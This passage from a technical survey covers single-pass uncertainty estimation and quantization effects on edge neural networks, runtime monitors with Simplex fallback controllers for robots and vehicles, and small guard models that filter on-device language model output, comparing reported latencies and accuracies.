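SNAP-UQ, the single-pass method that avoids exponentials, needs no history. An unusual input can disturb the way activations develop from layer to layer even when the final probabilities still look confident. At two or three chosen layers, a small predictor takes a compressed version of the previous layer's activations and predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$ for each activation $a_i$. Lamaakal and colleagues then compute how many spreads $z_i$ each activation lies from its prediction, average the squares over the $d_\ell$ activations of each layer $\ell$, and add up the layers with weights $w_\ell$:

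$$z_i = \frac{a_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad S = \sum_{\ell} \frac{w_\ell}{d_\ell} \sum_{i \in \ell} z_i^2$$

On familiar inputs the score should be near 1, because activations miss their predicted values by about one spread. If the predictor expects 1.0 with a spread of 0.5 and the activation is 3.0, it is four spreads off and contributes 16 to the average. A last step turns the score into an uncertainty between 0 and 1:

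$$U = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 m)$$

Here $m$ is large when the top answer has a low probability or a small lead. The developer fits the three $\beta$ values beforehand on a small labelled set that includes corrupted or unfamiliar inputs. The predictors add a few tens of kilobytes and typically less than 2% more arithmetic.

Lamaakal and colleagues tested SNAP-UQ on two microcontrollers, one with a few megabytes of storage and the other with less than one megabyte. The tasks were recognising spoken keywords and classifying small images from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset. Each cell in the table gives the program's size and the average time per input.

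| | Plain confidence | Early-exit ensemble | Deep ensemble | SNAP-UQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chip, speech | 220 kB, 60 ms | 360 kB, 85 ms | 290 kB, 70 ms | 182 kB, 52 ms |
| Larger chip, CIFAR-10 | 280 kB, 95 ms | 540 kB, 110 ms | 680 kB, 125 ms | 292 kB, 83 ms |
| Smaller chip, speech | 140 kB, 170 ms | 320 kB, 240 ms | 210 kB, 200 ms | 118 kB, 113 ms |
| Smaller chip, CIFAR-10 | 180 kB, 260 ms | did not fit | did not fit | 158 kB, 178 ms |

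On CIFAR-10, both ensembles ran out of memory on the smaller chip. This is plausible because the deep ensembles had three to five members, and that many copies of a 180 kB program would take up 540 to 900 kB.

The speeds are harder to believe. SNAP-UQ runs the same network as the plain confidence baseline and then does extra work, yet it is faster in every row, by 32% on the smaller chip for CIFAR-10. This is probably because the two were compiled differently. A note to the results describes SNAP-UQ as compiled to 8-bit integers with merged layers and does not mention this for the baseline, although according to the text all methods share the same quantization. The baseline also computes an entropy, but according to the paper this takes less than 0.1 ms, which is too little to explain the gap. The deep ensemble's times look odd as well. Three to five networks run one after another should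 take 180 to 300 ms in the first row, not 70. The comparison of times therefore cannot show how much time SNAP-UQ adds or saves.

The detection results do not depend on the compiler in this way. Lamaakal and colleagues ran each method on a stream that changed from clean to corrupted images of handwritten digits, and accuracy fell from 99.0% to 90.8%. They counted a drop as soon as accuracy over the last 100 images fell well below its normal range. SNAP-UQ raised the alarm after a median of 24 frames, the early-exit ensemble after 31, the deep ensemble after 35 and plain confidence after 42. At 30 frames per second, 24 frames take 0.8 seconds and 42 take 1.4. The order was the same on corrupted speech, where SNAP-UQ took 41 frames and plain confidence took 67. An alarm after 24 frames can warn of a lasting problem such as a dirty lens, but it comes too late to stop an isolated wrong output.

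SNAP-UQ's lead is smaller on harder images. Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.90 on digits, compared with 0.85 for the deep ensemble. On CIFAR-10, SNAP-UQ and Monte Carlo dropout both reached 0.87, and the deep ensemble reached 0.86.

### Disagreement between camera views

A moving robot's camera sees the same object from several positions. If the robot's distance estimates are right, a chair stays in one place while the robot drives past it. If the chair seems to jump, some of the estimates must be wrong. UfM\*, which Sudhakar and colleagues built on this idea, measures disagreement between views instead of between networks. For each frame, it works in five steps:

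1. The network estimates the distance to every pixel in a single pass.
2. The program groups the pixels into three-dimensional blobs, each with a position and a shape.
3. It projects the blobs from earlier frames into the current image, using the camera's known position, and pairs them with current blobs that they overlap.
4. It measures how far apart the paired blobs are in space and updates a running average of this disagreement.
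5. It calculates an uncertainty for each pixel from nearby blobs and adds the network's noise output.

Storing a room takes fewer than 700 blobs, or tens of kilobytes. On the Jetson, UfM\* with the noise output used 61 mJ per image, about 3% of the ensemble's energy. It was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.13 compared with the ensemble's 0.17. It also ran at 30 frames per second on a miniature car with a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, using 63 mJ per image.

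Most of the extra work, about 23 ms per frame, runs on the CPU. It can overlap with the network's next pass on the GPU, which lets the system keep up with the camera. But the uncertainty estimate for each frame isn't ready until about 52 ms after the network starts on that frame, and other programs on the CPU could delay it further.

UfM\* assumes that only the camera moves, so a walking pedestrian would look like a wrong estimate. It also misses errors that are the same from every view. In outdoor tests, where a network trained indoors was almost always wrong, both UfM\* and the ensemble reported far too little uncertainty. The disagreement between estimates can't exceed their range, so if they all lie within a metre of each other, the method registers at most a metre of disagreement, even if the true distance is 50 metres greater.

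### Quantized perception under distribution shift

Compression can reduce a network's accuracy on altered or unfamiliar images much more than on ordinary ones. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) rounded the weights of several image classifiers to 4 bits after training. For DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell only from 79.9% to 78.9%. It fell by about 4 points on very noisy versions of the photographs, and from 39.5% to 33.8% on versions with badly altered contrast. In a separate test, the network was trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then tested on sketches. Rounding did not change its ordinary accuracy but lowered its accuracy on sketches from 68.6% to 64.6%.

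These are the worst cases that Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues found. ResNet-50, an older type of network, lost almost nothing, but its file shrank only from 98 to 91 MB, so most of its weights were probably never quantized. A 3-bit version of DeiT-S is the clearest example of damage that a developer would underestimate by testing only on ordinary photographs. It still got 73.6% of those right, about 6 points fewer than the original, but it averaged 12% on the four worst corruptions, compared with 34% for the original.

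A plausible explanation is that shift brings the network closer to changing its mind. A network's decision margin is the gap between the raw scores of its top two answers. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) states the exact condition for a change in their order. With a margin $\gamma$, and changes $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ that quantization makes to the scores of the top answer and the runner-up, the order flips if and only if

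$$\Delta_2 - \Delta_1 > \gamma$$

*Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (Cha, Kwon and Lee, 2026) measured both the margin between the top two scores and the rounding error in a larger vision transformer. Corrupting the images shrank the margin by 46% but left the basic rounding error unchanged. For example, if quantization raises the runner-up's score by 0.6 relative to the top score, the answer stays the same on a clean image with a margin of 1.0 but changes on a corrupted image with a margin of 0.54.

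Setting activation scales beforehand makes this worse. If corruption narrows an activation's range, the device still uses the old step size, so different values round to the same number. Cha and colleagues found that a fifth of the activation channels lost at least half a bit of resolution in this way.

The proposed remedy, QuAR, shifts and rescales the activations back towards their original mean and spread before rounding them. The table gives accuracy on heavily corrupted photographs when both weights and activations are quantized.

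| Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy with QuAR |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 55.6% | about 59.4% |
| 8 bits | 54.4% | 60.4% |
| 6 bits | 47.7% | 54.4% |
| 4 bits | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3 bits | 28.4% | 36.0% |

QuAR also adds 3.8 points at full precision, so at most about half of its gain on the quantized versions comes from correcting for quantization. It needs no extra pass and ran only 7% slower than the plain model on a Jetson Orin Nano. Four methods that retrain parts of the network during use ran out of memory on the same board.

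Deng, Luo and colleagues also found that the gap between ordinary and corrupted images widens as precision falls (*Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks*, 2025). They proved that for linear models the extra loss is proportional to $1/2^{2n}$ at $n$ bits, so each bit removed quadruples it. Real networks follow this pattern less closely. For example, the 6-bit and 4-bit accuracies in the table are nearly equal, probably because Cha and colleagues used a different quantization method at 4 bits and below.

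However, *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that quantization made models that match images with text more robust to noise, blur and weather, with an average relative gain of 8.9%. It attributes the gain to rounding removing fine detail, including the noise. The same models became worse at recognising objects in unfamiliar styles, where fine detail helps. The loss on sketches in Recti-Q fits this pattern, but the loss on noisy images contradicts it. The effect of quantization on noisy inputs therefore seems to depend on the model, so a developer has to test it for each one.

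### Whether a quantized network deserves its confidence

A network can lose accuracy under shift without its confidence becoming misleading. Small rounding errors mostly flip answers with a thin margin, which should already have low confidence. With only two possible answers, a margin of 0.54 corresponds to a probability of about 63%. A device that flags anything below 80% would flag that answer both before and after quantization. The danger is greater at 3 bits, where errors may be large enough to flip confident answers too.

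Settling this would require comparing the same network's stated confidence with its accuracy on shifted inputs, before and after quantization. The accuracy figures from Recti-Q and QuAR do not provide this comparison. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls the interaction of quantization and calibration largely unexplored. Its own test compares a 4-bit model with 7.6 billion parameters to a 16-bit model with 0.5 billion from another developer, so it cannot separate the effect of precision from that of size. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, the effect of quantization on calibration varied with the pre-training data.

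*HiFA4* (2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of attention, the step in a language model that relates each token to the others. With simple 4-bit rounding, margins shrank even on questions that every version answered correctly. Smaller margins leave the model closer to an error, but an accuracy test cannot detect the change. Fitting a new temperature after quantization can correct confidence that is too high or too low overall, but it can't restore an answer that rounding has changed, because dividing all scores by the same number keeps their order.

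Training can reduce the damage from quantization. In *Quantization Meets OOD*, Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2025) showed that ordinary quantization during training also lowers accuracy on unfamiliar image styles. Because quantization rounds a network's weights, they then trained networks to be less sensitive to small weight changes. On DomainNet, a large collection of images in six styles, the original network got 41.0% right on styles it had not seen. Standard 4-bit training lowered this to 39.1%, while their 4-bit method reached 40.6%. At 8 bits, their method was slightly more accurate than the original network.

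The remedy helped much less where the accuracy loss was large. On the smaller dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, 4-bit training cut accuracy on unseen styles from 85.3% to 57.4%, and the remedy recovered only 2 points. Recti-Q adds a small trained correction, about 0.1 MB in size, to the last layer of a finished 4-bit network. It also recovered only part of the loss, 1.2 of 4.0 points on sketches.

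Jiang and colleagues also explain why an earlier study found no such damage. Its network had been pre-trained on ImageNet, which may already contain images like those the study treated as unseen. When Jiang and colleagues switched to that pre-trained network, 4-bit accuracy on paintings rose from 51% to 77%. Recti-Q also used networks pre-trained on ImageNet, so the accuracy losses it reports on unfamiliar styles may be too low.

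### What a single pass gives up

An ensemble contains several networks, so it can reveal that the training data allowed several different answers, which a single network can't show directly. SNAP-UQ's score indicates that an input is unusual for the network, which is often, but not always, a sign that the answer is wrong. The score also doesn't distinguish uncertainty caused by noisy data from uncertainty caused by limited training. Sudhakar and colleagues note that single-pass methods are generally less robust under distribution shift than ensembles.

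Extra passes can still improve uncertainty estimates. Running all ten ensemble members on every frame and adding the disagreement between views gave a negative log-likelihood of 0.72, compared with 1.11 for the single-network version. Lower is better on this measure, which penalises confident errors. However, the full version used 1,810 mJ per image instead of 61. On CIFAR-10, an enlarged SNAP-UQ matched the deep ensemble on two measures of probability quality but had a higher expected calibration error (0.021 against 0.015). A small ensemble therefore remains a reasonable choice for a device with spare time and memory. On a small microcontroller, the realistic alternative to a single-pass score is plain confidence, which SNAP-UQ clearly outperformed on corrupted data.

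Comparisons on real hardware are still limited. The most useful one would run plain confidence, SNAP-UQ and an ensemble of the same network on one microcontroller with identical compiler settings. Some published time and energy figures for ensembles are estimates rather than direct measurements. *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints* (2026) measured the time and energy of single passes on a chip and multiplied them by the number of passes to estimate the totals for Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles. This omits generating random numbers for dropout and fetching several sets of weights from external memory, so the true totals could be higher.

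Worst-case times are missing too. SNAP-UQ's times are averages over 1,000 runs with interrupts switched off, and a device in use has to handle interrupts. QuAR has not yet run with the integer arithmetic that many edge accelerators require. The miniature car used a quantized depth network, but the calibration figures for UfM\* come from tests on a desktop GPU, so they do not show whether its uncertainty estimates stay well calibrated after quantization.

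## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

An uncertainty estimate makes a device safer only if something acts on it. In a vehicle or robot, two small programs usually do this. A runtime monitor checks the main model during operation, and a fallback controller takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. The fallback might brake a car, hold a drone in place or stop a robot arm.

### What a monitor can check

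*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) distinguishes monitors of a model's inputs, internal layers and outputs, and contrasts all three with monitors that apply fixed safety rules. These rules often concern the machine's physical state, such as its speed or its distance from a wall.

| What it checks | Example of an alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
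| Inputs | The camera image is darker than any in the training data | A normal-looking image that the model misreads |
| Internal activations | A layer's values are far from those on familiar inputs, as in SNAP-UQ | An error that leaves the activations looking normal |
| Outputs | A detected pedestrian vanishes for one frame and then reappears | A pedestrian the model never detects |
| Physical state | The robot is moving too fast for its distance from a wall | A hazard that no sensor measures |

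Monitors that use internal activations are the hardest to fit on an edge device, because the compiler may have merged the layers they need. Quantization also changes the activations, so a developer has to refit the alarm thresholds for each build. Monitors of physical state avoid both problems because they don't use the network's internals.

Monitors of a network's inputs and internals can also reject a lot of good data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested several on a network that uses camera images to help an aircraft land. Its measures included residual hazard (the hazard that remains with a monitor in place) and availability cost (the useful performance lost to alarms), both from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022). Monitors for unapproved operating conditions and unfamiliar images together cut the residual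 hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, at an availability cost of 0.275. A further monitor of the network's own behaviour added almost nothing on corrupted images.

Failures seem even harder to predict in robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), three monitors had average AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.68 (chance is 0.5) on the first task.

### The Simplex architecture

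The standard way to combine a monitor with a fallback is the Simplex architecture, which control engineers proposed in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control software during operation. It works as follows:

1. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, proposes an action. Nobody has verified this controller.
2. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still bring the machine to safety after that action.
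3. If it could, the action goes to the motors.
4. If it could not, a switch discards the action and connects the fallback, which engineers have proved to work from a known set of states, the recoverable set.
5. Once the machine is well inside that set again, the monitor can return control to the network.

The switch must happen while the fallback can still recover. Let $T_{\text{exit}}(x)$ be the shortest time in which any command from the main controller could take the machine from its present state $x$ out of the recoverable set. The rule is then

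$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{switch}} < T_{\text{exit}}(x)$$

A car travelling at 60 mph (26.8 metres per second) needs about 60 m to stop if its fallback controller brakes at 6 m/s². If a stationary obstacle is 75 m ahead, the car must start braking within 15 m, or 0.56 seconds. Detection takes 0.2 seconds and the brakes take another 0.2 to respond, so the car stops in time. If the obstacle only becomes visible at 68 m, the car has 0.3 seconds but still needs 0.4, so it hits the obstacle even though the monitor worked correctly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends giving each monitored condition a required response and a deadline for that response.

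The international standards body ASTM has an aviation standard for this design, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269. It mainly covers drones and applies to functions, including machine-learning ones, that developers have not built to the usual aerospace standards. The standard offers this approach, called run-time assurance, as an alternative or addition to proving each component safe at design time.

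F3269 adds an input manager to the monitor, switch and fallback. This program validates data from unproven sources and checks it for consistency before the other safety components use it. The standard also separates the limits the aircraft must never cross from the threshold that triggers the fallback. The threshold has to leave enough room for the fallback to work.

The system covers an operating condition only if both a monitor and a fallback work there. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped write the standard's second edition, explain in *ASTM F3269* that designers must close any gaps in coverage or forbid operation in those conditions. The monitor, switch and fallback also need the level of assurance that the unproven function's job would require. Developers must therefore meet the usual burden of proof, but for these smaller programs instead of the unproven function. One goal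 of the standard is to let developers upgrade that function without repeating much of the certification. This could make it easier to replace a network with a quantized build, provided the monitor doesn't depend on the network's internals.

### A pendulum and a rover

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes two working examples, each built on a single AMD chip. A hypervisor, which splits one computer into isolated virtual machines, kept the neural network apart from the monitor and fallback controller. Only the side with the monitor and fallback could control the motors.

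An AMD ZCU102 board controlled the first machine, a pendulum that has to balance upright on a rotating arm. The 769-parameter network had three processor cores and 2 GB of memory, while the safe side had one core and 256 MB. The safe side ran the monitor every 2 ms and the control task every 4 ms.

The monitor combines the pendulum's two angles and two rotation speeds, written as a vector $x$, into an instability index:

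$$I = x^\top P x$$

Nesti and colleagues chose the matrix $P$ so that the fallback can recover from any state with an index below 1. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and hands control back once it falls below 0.1. The gap prevents rapid switching between the two controllers.

Computing the index took less than 0.4 microseconds, and the switching logic took at most 3.1 microseconds. The full path through the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms in 10,000 measurements, so the slowest run finished just 0.02 ms before its deadline. A longer test might well find a slower run, but the monitor also checks whether the network's output has arrived on time and can trigger the fallback if it is late.

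Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor checks only the pendulum's present state, not its predicted state after the network's next command. A bad command could therefore take the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the next check. They say this never happened in their tests, probably because their estimate of the recoverable set is much smaller than the true one.

The second machine was a wheeled rover with an AMD Kria KR260 board and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The LiDAR delivers data every 100 ms, which sets the deadline. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the fallback limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it. All 3,000 timed cycles met the deadline. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within 100 ms. The rover travels at most 0.3 m in that time, since its top speed is 3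 m/s.

The rover's side zones are less convincing. Nesti and colleagues made them small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They consider the small zones sufficient because the network's speed commands can't exceed 1 m/s. Safety at the sides therefore depends partly on the network, which the architecture is supposed to treat as untrustworthy. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover still reached the end of the corridor, but they report only one run.

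### Safe sets computed in advance or during operation

A monitor can compute during operation which states the machine might reach, or look up a safe set that engineers computed beforehand. Computing during operation is less cautious because it only has to consider the present situation, but the calculation is heavy and may miss the control deadline. Checking a precomputed set takes little computation, as the pendulum shows, but one set for all situations has to allow for the worst of them, so the fallback often takes over earlier than necessary.

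In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) combined the two for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. They divided the possible path curvatures into narrow ranges and computed a recoverable set for each. Computing the sets took about 100 minutes per fallback setting on a laptop. During operation, the monitor estimates the curvature ahead and uses only the states that belong to every set that applies.

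This check took 0.028 ms on average. The slowest of 81,749 checks took 4.13 ms, about 150 times the average but only 8% of the 50 ms control period. The robot had a 35-watt Intel processor, so the same check would take longer on a microcontroller.

Predicting one control period ahead kept the robot within 0.98 m of its path in an idealised simulation with deliberate steering faults, but the real robot strayed by more than 11 m with the same setting. The table combines the tests on circular tracks.

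| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Fallback interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The mathematical proof applied to a simplified model of the robot that left out some of the real robot's dynamics, probably including wheel slip and motor delays. Jäger and colleagues compensated by predicting further ahead, but they found the right distance by trial and error, so the proof alone no longer guarantees safety. Predicting further ahead also makes the fallback intervene earlier, which brings back some of the caution they had hoped to remove.

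### A verified check on perception

The pendulum's monitor can measure the angles directly, but a car's monitor first has to detect the obstacles. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, therefore adds a simple LiDAR detector to the neural network. Its designers proved that it finds any obstacle at distance $d$ whose height $h$ satisfies

$$h \ge kd + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. From this they calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the network misses an obstacle that the LiDAR detector finds, the car brakes to a halt.

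This design often brakes for objects beside the lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane but only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane. The researchers tested this in a driving simulator by making the network ignore a parked obstacle, with ten runs per case.

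| | Runs with a collision, obstacle in the lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex with lane estimates | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The lane estimates removed most of the unnecessary stops. In a separate simulator, the safety layer could send the obstacle's location to the planning software, which then found a way past it in 29 of 39 runs. But the safety proof assumes working sensors and covers only stationary obstacles and vehicles moving away, so it suits motorways better than streets where a pedestrian may step into the road.

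### The cost of false alarms

Even a low false-alarm rate per frame adds up quickly. A camera at 30 frames per second delivers 108,000 frames an hour. If the monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them, that makes

$$108{,}000 \times 0.001 = 108 \text{ false alarms an hour}$$

If a real hazard occurs once in ten hours, only about one alarm in 1,080 is genuine.

A common remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. Its benefit is limited because consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause another. If errors in different frames were independent, the probability of five consecutive false alarms would be $0.001^5 = 10^{-15}$, or roughly one case in a million years of driving. But if each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the 108 alarms form about 11 episodes an hour. About 7 of these last for at least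 five frames, so requiring five alarms in a row removes only about a third of the episodes.

Waiting also uses time that the fallback may need. With the five-frame rule, the response can come 167 ms after a hazard appears, and a car at 60 mph travels 4.5 m in that time. In the braking example, this delay would use 0.17 of the available 0.56 seconds. The delay can be longer if the monitor sometimes misses the hazard. If it detects a real hazard in 90% of frames, independently each time, the chance of five detections in a row is 59%. Requiring only four detections out of five raises the chance to 92%.

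Jäger and colleagues faced a similar tradeoff when estimating the path's curvature. Using only a few nearby points made the monitor react to sensor noise, but using many could hide a sharp bend. On the real robot, they used points from a longer stretch of the path to avoid false alarms.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the fallback does. Slowing a rover for a moment does little harm. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes emergency braking on an empty motorway as clearly unacceptable. It also describes handing control to a human driver as a problem, because people lose concentration when they supervise a machine for a long time.

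### Can a small monitor make an opaque model acceptable?

Engineers can't prove how a large network will behave in every situation, but they can prove properties of a small program, so they may not need to understand the network. The machine stays safe whatever the network does, as long as the machine starts in the recoverable set, the monitor always switches to the fallback in time, and the fallback always works.

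*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) argues that a neural network with a monitor could be free of failures, but that a network alone is unlikely to be, because attackers have many ways to fool it. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues describe pairing a network with a monitor as separating capability from authority. The network can propose any action, but it controls the machine only while the monitor's conditions hold.

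The argument requires a safe fallback at every moment. A rover can stop, but stopping may be dangerous for a car in the fast lane, and a drone over a crowd may have nowhere to land. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a main controller that plans its actions so that a safe fallback is always available. For example, a car might keep a longer distance from the one in front. This reduces performance somewhat, as does F3269's rule against operating where no fallback works. A fallback can also do more than stop the machine. Jackson and colleagues note that the Boeing 777 has a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

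The monitor must also not fail in the same conditions as the network. Suppose the network misses 1% of obstacles and the monitor misses 5%. If these failures are independent, 0.05% of obstacles get past both. But if half of the network's misses happen in fog that also blinds the monitor, at least 0.5% get past both, which is at least ten times as many. The rover's network and monitor use the same LiDAR measurements, so a faulty LiDAR could cause both to fail.

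The same weakness affects *Synergistic Simplex*. Its proof allows the safety layer to use lane estimates because lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other, but this doesn't rule out a common cause of failure. In the simulated car, one network produces both from the same camera and LiDAR, so a single bad input could plausibly corrupt both. Bansal and colleagues give formulas for the accident risk when both faults occur. If a lane error causes an accident 20% of the time, a missed obstacle does so 50% of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer 50% of the time, that risk is 40%. It would be 20% if the safety layer didn't use lane estimates and 60% without any safety layer. They accept the extra risk in exchange for fewer unnecessary stops, and their guarantee doesn't cover such double faults.

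Using different sensors makes shared failures less likely. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the example of comparing distances from a LiDAR with those from a stereo camera. On boards where the processors share memory, a hypervisor may not fully prevent the main model from delaying the monitor. Running the monitor on a separate chip would protect it from these delays but add size, weight and power consumption.

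A monitor's hardest task is detecting the hazard. According to Jackson and colleagues, a car's monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary and prevent accidents in a wide range of conditions, but a conventional monitor can't do all three. In snow, a monitor that brakes when a tenth of the laser points hit something nearby could miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer points. If it is sensitive enough to detect the motorcycle, it may brake for snowflakes. To tell them apart, it needs complex perception software, which is hard to verify, like the main model. Easier proofs would not solve this, because nobody can state precisely which sensor readings count as a motorcycle.

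Their solution makes the main system supply evidence. It selects laser points that show a clear path, and the LiDAR signs its data cryptographically so that the main system can't alter it. The monitor only checks that the points are genuine, far enough away and close enough together to leave no gap for an obstacle. Finding suitable points between the snowflakes may take sophisticated software, but checking them is quick, which suits a small device. The method relies on working sensors and brakes, and a pedestrian could still step off the pavement into a path that was clear when checked.

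Monitors of this kind cannot detect some hazards. Zheng and colleagues point out that certain safety properties depend on future behaviour or on physical states that no sensor measures, while others take too long to check. Engineers can also forget to specify a hazard. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor of a perception network's outputs detected 29 of 31 failures in difficult scenarios, with no false alarms in normal operation, but missed the other two because its rules did not cover them. A small monitor therefore makes an opaque network acceptable only for hazards that engineers have anticipated and can express as measurable quantities, such as angle, speed or distance. Safety still depends on the network itself for other errors, such as misreading a road sign while driving smoothly within every limit.

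## Content filters beside an on-device language model

A content filter usually relies on a guard model that is itself a language model, because how harmful a text is can't be measured like speed or distance. For example, whether an answer about medicines is helpful or dangerous depends on its meaning and on the question.

### Where a guard model can run

*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak et al., 2024) describes a common design. Meta fine-tunes an ordinary language model on conversations labeled for safety. The guard reads a prompt, or a prompt and its reply, and writes "safe" or "unsafe". If the text is unsafe, it then lists the violated categories by number. The verdict comes first, so the user waits mainly for the guard to read the text.

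A developer can run the guard on the prompt, on the finished reply or on the reply as it streams. The table shows how long the user waits for the first word in each case. The waits are for a 160-token reply written at 35 tokens a second, the chat model's speed in the earlier example, and each check is assumed to take 0.2 seconds.

| What the guard checks | Wait before the first word | What can go wrong |
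|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 0.2 s | A harmless-looking prompt leads to a harmful reply |
| The finished reply, before the user sees it | 4.8 s | The wait grows with the length of the reply |
| Each ten-token piece, before the user sees it | 0.5 s | The guard judges a piece without knowing what follows |
| The reply while the user reads it | Almost none | The user sees harmful text before the guard stops it |

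Holding text back adds delay, while showing it immediately creates what *Predict, Don't React* (2026) calls an exposure window. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise. A buffer collects the reply in short pieces that end at punctuation marks. The guard checks all the text so far while the chat model writes the next piece, and the user sees only the pieces the guard has passed.

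Yu and colleagues simulated a filter that checked a chat model's replies in 16 pieces, taking 36 ms per check. Pausing the model for every check added 576 ms to each reply. Checking each piece while the model wrote the next added only 36 ms when the model wrote at up to 160 tokens a second, because writing a piece took longer than checking one.

On a phone, however, the guard would slow the chat model down. SentGuard's 4 billion parameters take up 2.25 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, more than the 1.69 GB of the 3-billion-parameter chat model in the example. Even if the phone read the guard's weights only once per ten-token piece, it would read 13% more data from memory than with the chat model alone.

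Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, judges a reply after every token. It flags the reply only if two tokens in a row look harmful, which avoids some false alarms. The smallest version has 0.6 billion parameters, so at 4.5 bits per parameter it would add 20% to the data read per token. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), judging partial replies is about two points less accurate than judging finished ones.

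Checking a reply many times also gives the guard more chances to raise a false alarm. SentGuard detected 90.5% of harmful replies within the first two pieces but flagged 7.4% of safe replies at some point. An 8-billion-parameter guard made for finished replies flagged 45% of safe replies on Yu and colleagues' own test set. That set resembles SentGuard's training data, and on four other sets the larger guard flagged 5 to 20%. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes such losses to training guards on complete replies and then having them judge incomplete ones.

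A much smaller alternative uses the chat model's internal activations instead of its text. The classifier in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) has 12.6 million parameters, 0.16% as many as the 8-billion-parameter model it monitors. But like other activation-based monitors, it is hard to fit on an edge device and needs retesting for each build.

Prompt and reply checks can also depend on each other. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) tested a small language model that answers from retrieved documents. The final check was right 96.0% of the time when given those documents and 69.5% without them.

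### Guards small enough for a device

Researchers usually report a guard's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall $R$ (the share of harmful texts that the guard flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a guard flags 100 texts, 90 of them harmful, and misses another 30 harmful ones, its precision is 90%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is 82%.

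The table compares Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 and the smallest Qwen3Guard with three other small guards, from *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025), *GLiGuard* (2026) and *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026). The tests differ, so results are comparable only within a row.

| Small guard | Size | Time per check on a phone | Result | Larger model on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 1.1 billion parameters, 440 MB | up to 2.5 s to the first token | F1 of 90.4% in English | 93.9% (8 billion) |
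| LiteLMGuard | 15 million parameters | about 0.135 s | 94% of harmful prompts blocked | about 4 points higher (ShieldGemma) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion parameters | not measured | F1 of 88.1% on prompts, 82.0% on replies | 90.0% and 83.9% (8 billion) |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion parameters | not measured | F1 of 87.7% on prompts | 89.4% (7 billion) |
| MobileGrail, 4-bit | 2 billion parameters, 3.67 GiB in use | 4.7 s | 19.0% of violations missed | 3.4% missed (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

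On English text, the small guards lose only about two to four points, but the gap can be wider in other languages. On harmful prompts in about 40 languages, the smallest Qwen3Guard scored 74.8% and the largest 85.0%. The Qwen averages are also inflated because they use the better of a strict and a loose setting for each test. With the strict setting throughout, the small guard averages 84.7% on English prompts and the large one 86.2%, slightly below the 87.0% of an earlier 7-billion-parameter guard.

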